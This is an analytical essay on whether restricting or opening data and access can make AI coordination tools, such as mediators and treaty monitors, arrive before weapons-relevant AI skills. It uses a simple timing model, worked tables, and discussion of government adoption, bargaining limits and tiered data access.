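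Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and an automatic update delivers it. Computers that don't get the update stay vulnerable, like those in the hospitals hit by WannaCry. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Biology can be harder still, because knowing how a virus works doesn't guarantee a vaccine. HIV still has none after four decades of research.

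The premise that scarce inputs matter more for defence is therefore reasonable for a company's own code and logs, at least if the company can act on what it learns. The premise is much weaker for measurements of dangerous viruses. Someone designing a pathogen could use those measurements directly. They may also help a vaccine developer, but the vaccine would still have to work, pass trials and reach billions of people.

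Secrecy has a drawback when outsiders could have helped. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasts open-source software with a minefield. Programmers who read published code may find and fix its flaws, but an army that publishes the location of its mines learns almost nothing in return. Most of the data that the Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict probably falls between these two cases, which is a reason for tiered access.

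### States have weapons programmes too

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Restricting data should mainly hold back the same people. A well-funded state is often outside that zone, because it can run the experiments itself.

An advantage for states does not necessarily improve safety. States built every nuclear arsenal and the largest biological weapons programmes, including the Soviet one that produced an anthrax weapon. US nuclear test records can help a model check that old warheads are safe, but they could also help it design new ones.

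Access meant for defence can also serve attack. A list of serious unfixed flaws is useful to a spy agency, and a government may prefer to keep such a flaw open, as the National Security Agency did before WannaCry. CyberScoop reports that Daybreak gives governments and companies unreleased models for defensive work, and Anthropic plans to extend Glasswing with the help of the US and allied governments. The companies can set rules and monitor use, but an agency could take what it learns about a flaw and use it elsewhere.

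There is still a good case for letting only states have these inputs. States are few, they have territory and people to lose, and other states can threaten them or negotiate with them. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not respond to threats or negotiation. But this is a much stronger reason to keep pathogen data away from small groups than to give states better weapons models. It also gives little reason to worry less about war between states, which coordination tools are meant to reduce.

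### Data from one party or from several

Data is easier to get for weapons work than for coordination. A weapons programme can train a model on its own government's data without asking anyone abroad, but a model that monitors a treaty or proposes terms to two armies needs information that rivals must agree to share.

Suppose a monitoring model needs data from five governments, each of which has a 70 percent chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is

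$$0.7^5\approx 17\%.$$

Now suppose that each of the same governments has only a 10 percent chance of training a weapons model on its own data. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%.$$

In practice, these decisions depend on one another. A government may agree to share only if its rivals do, and a treaty can arrange for all of them to share at once. But one refusal also gives the others a reason to refuse.

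Sharing first can weaken a side's bargaining position. If one army in the earlier buffer-zone example reveals that it would settle for 10 kilometres, the other can insist on that distance. Both would do better if they could safely give their limits to the same mediator, but each has a reason to wait for the other to share first.

Some protective skills don't have this problem. A bank can defend its network with its own logs, a city can look for a new disease in its own wastewater, and a diplomat can use a private AI adviser that draws on only one government's files. Scarce data is more likely to delay tools that rivals would all have to trust, such as shared mediators and monitors.

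### Neutral bodies, disclosure and satellite images

Rivals can give data to a neutral body instead of to each other, as states do with the IAEA and the CTBTO, or they can let an outsider collect it. After Egypt and Israel agreed in 1975 to separate their forces in the Sinai, the United States made regular reconnaissance flights there and gave the results to both sides and to the UN. Both sides found the pictures useful enough to accept, even though the United States was Israel's main arms supplier and so wasn't neutral in the usual sense.

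A similar arrangement could supply an AI monitor with data today, but both parties would have to consent, and either could withdraw that consent. It is also far easier for an outsider to photograph troops than to learn what a government would privately accept.

One party can also publish its own data without waiting for the others. In 2010 the United States announced that its stockpile held 5,113 nuclear warheads. Russia has never published an equivalent total, so a model comparing the two arsenals must still rely on estimates of Russia's. In early 2022 the United States and Britain published intelligence that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. The warning was correct, but several European governments doubted it, partly because they couldn't check the sources. Unilateral disclosures work best when others can confirm them, which is often impossible without exposing a spy or a satellite's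 abilities.

No one needs permission to use open sources. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 new missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert, and any government or AI developer could have bought the same images. Such images may already remove much of the access bottleneck for large objects above ground.

Satellite images are much less useful for other questions. A photograph of a silo doesn't show whether there is a missile inside, or what a government would accept in return for giving the silo up. A government can also cut off the supply, as the United States did temporarily in March 2025, when it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government programme. A monitor that several rivals rely on would need images from companies in more than one country, so that no single government could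 cut off all its images.

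## When controlling an input changes the order of arrival

Anyone can buy a satellite image within days, but a government may take years to let an AI system read its diplomatic cables. That delay can determine which of two skills arrives first, even if the underlying models were good enough for both long before. Whether it does depends on what else is delaying each skill.

### A timing model

Let $T_g$ be the date when general ability is sufficient for a skill, $T_d$ the date when enough suitable data exists, and $T_a$ the date when the system gets access to the information, place or instrument it needs. People can use the skill from the latest of these dates:

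$$T=\max(T_g,\,T_d,\,T_a).$$

The latest of the three dates determines when the skill arrives. Moving either of the other two earlier has no effect, and delaying one of them matters only if it becomes the latest.

One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* describes a small real case in which an AI system carried out systematic reviews, which gather and analyse the studies on a question. The system was more accurate than human reviewers and could do twelve years of work in two days. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases. A more capable model with the same permissions would have had the same problem.

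Now suppose models will be capable enough to mediate between two governments at month 6. The training data already exists, but the governments won't let the system see the information it needs until month 30. For a certain weapons skill, models will be capable enough at month 12, the training data will exist at month 18, and access isn't a problem. The weapons skill therefore arrives at month 18, a year before mediation.

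| Change | Coordination usable | Weapons usable | Arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 18 | Weapons |
| Models can mediate at month 1 instead of 6 | 30 | 18 | Weapons |
| All general progress pauses for 12 months | 30 | 24 | Weapons |
| Governments grant access at month 10 | 10 | 18 | Coordination |
| Weapons data arrives 8 months late | 30 | 26 | Weapons |
| Weapons data arrives 13 months late | 30 | 31 | Coordination |
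| Access at month 24, and weapons data 8 months late | 24 | 26 | Coordination |

Granting access at any time before month 18 reverses the order. So does delaying the weapons data by more than 12 months. A combination of smaller steps also works if the months gained on access and the months of delay add up to more than 12. A general pause would work only if it lasted more than 18 months and the governments kept moving towards access during it.

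Even if the coordination skill arrives first, its lead may be too short. With access at month 10, it leads by eight months. New START took about a year to negotiate and ten more months to enter into force, so eight months might be enough for a ceasefire or a hotline but probably not for a treaty with inspections.

Nobody knows these dates in advance, and a skill that needs several uncertain inputs tends to arrive later than the average date for any one of them. Suppose a government is equally likely to grant access at month 10 or month 20, for an average of month 15. If a shared monitor needs access from five such governments that decide independently, it has access from all five at month 19.7 on average, because all five choose month 10 in only 1 of 32 cases.

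The model is useful only if skills continue to need different inputs. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner expects AI abilities to remain extremely uneven. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. If Reed is right, specialised inputs could still matter after AI does most AI research.

General ability may not arrive for every skill at once either. In a November 2026 essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, James Tillman discusses models that keep improving as they spend far more computing power on a task than they did in training. He expects this to work best where small improvements are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and hacking. It is much harder to tell whether one draft of a ceasefire is slightly better than another, so extra computing power might speed the arrival of hacking skills more than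 that of mediation skills.

### When better models need less data

So far we have assumed that $T_d$, the date when there is enough data, doesn't depend on general ability. But a more capable model may need fewer examples, which would move $T_d$ earlier even if no one collects more data.

Suppose a weapons programme has an eighth of the data it needs. Its data doubles every $s$ months, and the amount it needs halves every $h$ months as general models improve. It needs three doublings or halvings in total, so

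$$T_d=\frac{3}{1/s+1/h}.$$

| Weapons programme's data | Date if the need stays the same | Date if the need halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 | 12 |
| Doubles every 12 months because of controls | 36 | 18 |
| Stops growing because of controls | Never | 36 |

If the amount of data needed stays the same, controls that halve the rate of data growth delay the weapons skill by 18 months, so it arrives after coordination, which arrives at month 30. If the amount needed halves every year, the same controls delay the weapons skill by only six months, and it still arrives first. In that case, even a complete stop to new data delays the skill by two years instead of blocking it permanently.

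A central question is therefore how quickly the need falls. The most direct evidence comes from *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), in which researchers trained 12 models of 20 million to 300 million parameters without documents from one domain (astronomy, the programming language Rust, or Chinese), then put the documents back. Eleven closed half of the accuracy gap with 1.9 to 7.5 percent of the domain text that a model starting from scratch would have needed. That share showed no trend with model size, whereas the earlier protein and medicine experiments showed opposite trends.

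In another test, the researchers initially left predicting the names of countries' capitals out of the training of two 7-billion-parameter models, then added it at different stages. To reach the target level, the third-last saved versions needed 15 and 22 percent as many tokens as untrained models, and the final versions needed 1.8 and 1.1 percent. Three earlier versions of each model never reached that level, so the saving in tokens may appear late and rather suddenly.

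In the same experiment, the saving from general learning seems to come mainly when new data fits what the model already knows. When the researchers assigned the capitals to the wrong countries, the final version needed 12 times as many tokens as it did for the true ones, but an untrained model needed only 1.3 times as many. The test probably exaggerates the saving, because the models still saw the capitals' names throughout training and just weren't trained to predict them. The tests that removed whole documents are closer to a real restriction.

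A weapons programme would already start from a trained model, so it would benefit only from what the next generation saves beyond the current one. These experiments don't measure that saving. A fall to 2 percent is a factor of 50, which is more than the programme's eightfold shortage, but it compares a trained model with an untrained one.

Researchers could measure it with a harmless stand-in for weapons data. They would fine-tune several generations of models on increasing amounts of the stand-in data and record how much each generation needs to reach a fixed score. If the amount falls steadily, $T_d$ is moving earlier by itself, and the rate of the fall gives $h$. If the amount stays flat, a data delay keeps its full length. They should also test each generation with none of the data. If those scores approach the fixed score, the models are working out the missing content, and withholding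 it will soon have no effect. In the filtering experiments, by contrast, models without the data fell further behind as they grew.

Other work suggests that specialised data becomes less important but remains useful. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) looks at language models for political science, including ConfliBERT, which specialises in text about conflict. It concludes that building such a model from specialised text adds less as general models improve, and that fine-tuning a general model will suffice for more and more tasks. But fine-tuning still requires examples of the task. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025), specialised models still outperformed general ones at larger sizes. One with 14 billion parameters predicted text in its field better than a general model while using 4.3 times less computing power.

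When developers get access to data also matters somewhat. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared adding chemistry, music and mathematical-proof data during the main training run with adding it only afterwards. Early inclusion reduced the general training needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 1.75. A foundation that publishes mediation cases should therefore try to finish them before developers begin their next large training runs. Data added afterwards still works, so missing one of those runs would only be a setback.

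### Fixed delays in a fast-moving field

General ability can shorten the wait for data, but not a security review. If general progress ran twice as fast in the original example, models could mediate at month 3, but the governments still wouldn't grant access until month 30.

A fixed delay also leaves its users further behind when progress is fast. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, makes this point about the US government, which she finds is adopting AI more slowly than the private sector. If some measure of capability doubles every $d$ months, an office that gets each model $L$ months late is behind by a factor of

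$$2^{L/d}.$$

Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its cloud for top-secret US government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). If AI capability doubles every 12 months, the newest models after an 18-month delay are 2.8 times as capable as the ones in use. If it doubles every four months, they are about 23 times as capable. Even at that faster rate, a one-month delay would make the newest models only 19 percent more capable than the ones in use.

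Governments can shorten these delays when a senior official insists. In a January memo, Pete Hegseth ordered officials at the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). Anyone who refuses a data request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth also called "data hoarding" a national security risk, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. These deadlines are targets, and meeting them would be a big change from 18 months.

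But Hegseth wants the data for fighting wars. The memo sets out seven leading projects, including one to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and none mentions negotiation or arms control. Vaintrob reports that the department accounts for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. Unless someone makes a similar effort for diplomats, the access date for military skills will probably move up more than the date for coordination skills.

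### Opening inputs and withholding them

People who want coordination to come first can open inputs for it or withhold inputs from weapons work.

| | Opening inputs for coordination | Withholding inputs from weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | One government for a private adviser, or every party for a shared mediator or monitor | Everyone who holds the data or could produce it |
| How reversible it is | Owners can stop supplying new information but can't recall what others have seen | Owners can release the data whenever they like but can't undo a leak |
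| How long the effect lasts | Until someone withdraws access, or until others would have opened the inputs anyway | Until someone leaks or remeasures the data, or better models need less of it |

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two main reasons for preferring to speed up helpful tools. One is that it is more cooperative. Many people are trying to advance powerful technologies and would be harmed by delays, so trying to slow those technologies down creates opponents. Almost everyone can support a useful tool, whatever their priorities.

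Forethought also thinks speeding up applications is easier than slowing them down. A single team can build a tool without anyone else's consent, but if one investor or developer gives up a dangerous project, another may take it on. Forethought still wants some work on slowing dangerous applications, though it considers that work less promising and less neglected.

These reasons are strongest for public data. A foundation can pay for mediation cases without anyone's permission, but it can't open two governments' files. In the worked example, lack of access holds back the coordination skill, so opening those files requires the kind of agreement that Forethought hopes to avoid. Withholding data can also be easier than Forethought suggests if one government funds most of the sensitive measurements, as may be true of pathogen data.

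### Forethought's doubts about lasting effects

Forethought doubts that anyone can speed up an application much for long. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a foundation pays for work that companies would have done later, the companies may do less of it, and progress returns to its old path. AI may also make the same work very cheap in a few years. In the timing model, the data would have existed soon anyway in each of these cases, so the foundation gained less time than it thought.

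The work might also become irrelevant, as older machine-translation tools did when deep learning replaced them. Forethought therefore prefers projects that produce benefits quickly, or general investments such as good datasets, to software built around a particular model's weaknesses. A new kind of model can still learn from a dataset such as a well-made record of a negotiation.

A short-lived gain can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial moment or if early progress makes later progress easier. Forethought recommends looking for applications that the market neglects and work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human participants or biological experiments that can't be sped up. Mediation data fits this description well, since it has few buyers and needs experienced diplomats.

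A separate worry is that any useful application could speed up AI as a whole, for example by attracting investment. Forethought expects this effect to be very small for automated negotiation, which has little to do with the main work of improving AI and might even draw talented people away from it.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the same idea to an international AI project. It proposes giving the project a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at the most dangerous abilities, whereas many other proposals would put all of the most advanced AI development inside such a project. Governments would encourage helpful tools with grants, prizes and promises to buy them once they exist.

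The article acknowledges that someone might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. Keeping the fine-tuning data out of reach could help. But data controls would do little about automating AI research, the ability the article describes as most dangerous. AI companies produce the code and experimental results for that skill themselves every day, so outsiders have no scarce dataset to withhold.

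### Adoption and trust

A strong objection is that users' reluctance may delay coordination tools more than a lack of data does. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that how much harm errors do explains much of where AI agents work well today. A poor report from a research tool wastes an hour, while a shopping agent's mistake can lose the user money. An error in peace talks could do far more harm than either, so negotiators have good reason to wait for a long record of success before using these tools.

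In the timing model, this adds a delay after the latest of the three dates. Suppose governments grant access at month 10 but take another 12 months to trust the mediator, while the weapons programme needs only three months to start using its new skill. Governments then start using the mediator for coordination at month 22, one month after the weapons skill comes into use, so opening access early no longer puts coordination first.

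However, diplomats can start building trust in the mediator before it has access. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, an online essay on AI tools for coordination, suggests practising on low-stakes negotiations. If diplomats spent the first ten months using the mediator on trade paperwork and role plays, they might need only a few more months to trust it once it had access to the real files.

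Adoption can also be fast inside one organisation. More than 1.6 million people used GenAI.mil in its first six months, according to the Department of War (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption has sped up but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies. Neither case is much evidence of how rivals would adopt a shared tool, because nobody can order two hostile governments to trust the same mediator.

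They would have reason to be careful, because a reader of the coordination essay points out that if every negotiation tool runs on the same few models, they will all handle the same kinds of conflict badly and favour the same positions. The discussion also mentions the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that two parties with private limits will sometimes miss a deal that would benefit both, however well a mediator designs the process.

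Take the two armies that disagree about a buffer zone. One needs a width of at least $a$ and the other accepts at most $b$, and each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A deal is possible whenever $b$ is at least $a$. But if the mediator wants both armies to report honestly, has no outside money to offer and can't force either to accept a loss, the best it can do is to propose a deal only when $b-a\ge\tfrac14$. This captures

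$$\frac{(3/4)^2/2}{1/2}=\frac{9}{16}\approx 56\%$$

of the possible deals. The missed deals are the ones with the least to gain, so the armies still get about 84 percent of the total benefit.

More records of past negotiations would not remove this loss, because the theorem concerns what these two armies are hiding now. Reliable information about their limits would help, but neither army wants to provide it. Participants in the discussion disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. Real negotiators don't calculate perfectly, they often meet again, and they can trade one issue against another.

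### Better advice for coercion

Access can also produce a skill that looks like coordination but serves one side. An AI that privately advises one government will usually arrive before one that mediates between both sides. The adviser might find terms that both sides prefer to war, but it might also help its government judge how hard it can push before the other side fights.

The Department of War's memo shows some demand for the second use. One of its seven projects aims to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure". Opening intelligence files to AI for that purpose would move $T_a$ forward for coercion, but someone counting how many skills had gained access would mistake it for progress on strategic advice.

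Forethought's article on international projects offers a partial answer. It argues that some abilities are good for a rival to have too, such as finding trades and treaties that benefit both sides. This suggests opening access to inputs first for tools that work only if both parties accept the result, and being slower to fund tools that model an opponent's weak points. The two kinds of tool overlap, because both require understanding the other side. Shared tools also have risks. The coordination essay lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the activities that confidential coordination could make easier.

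### One dataset for both purposes

Timing controls work badly when the protective skill and the dangerous one need the same data. Suppose a vaccine-design skill and a weapons skill both depend on measurements due at month 18. Withholding the measurements until month 31 delays both skills by 13 months and leaves their order unchanged.

Sometimes the same trained model can provide both skills. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took a drug-discovery model that avoided toxic molecules and made it seek them instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. The model needed toxicity data to learn which molecules to avoid, so removing that data would have made it worse at designing safe drugs.

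In such cases, only controls on who may use the data can change the order. If vaccine developers get the measurements at month 18 in a secure environment and everyone else has to wait, the protective skill has its own access date. Tiered systems such as the Biosecurity Data Levels are based on this idea. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes three similar approaches for AI models in computer security: promoting access for defenders, managing it, or denying it by default. It also treats critical organisations with weak security as a separate group. They may be the hardest to help, since a hospital without a security team gains little from permission to use a powerful model.
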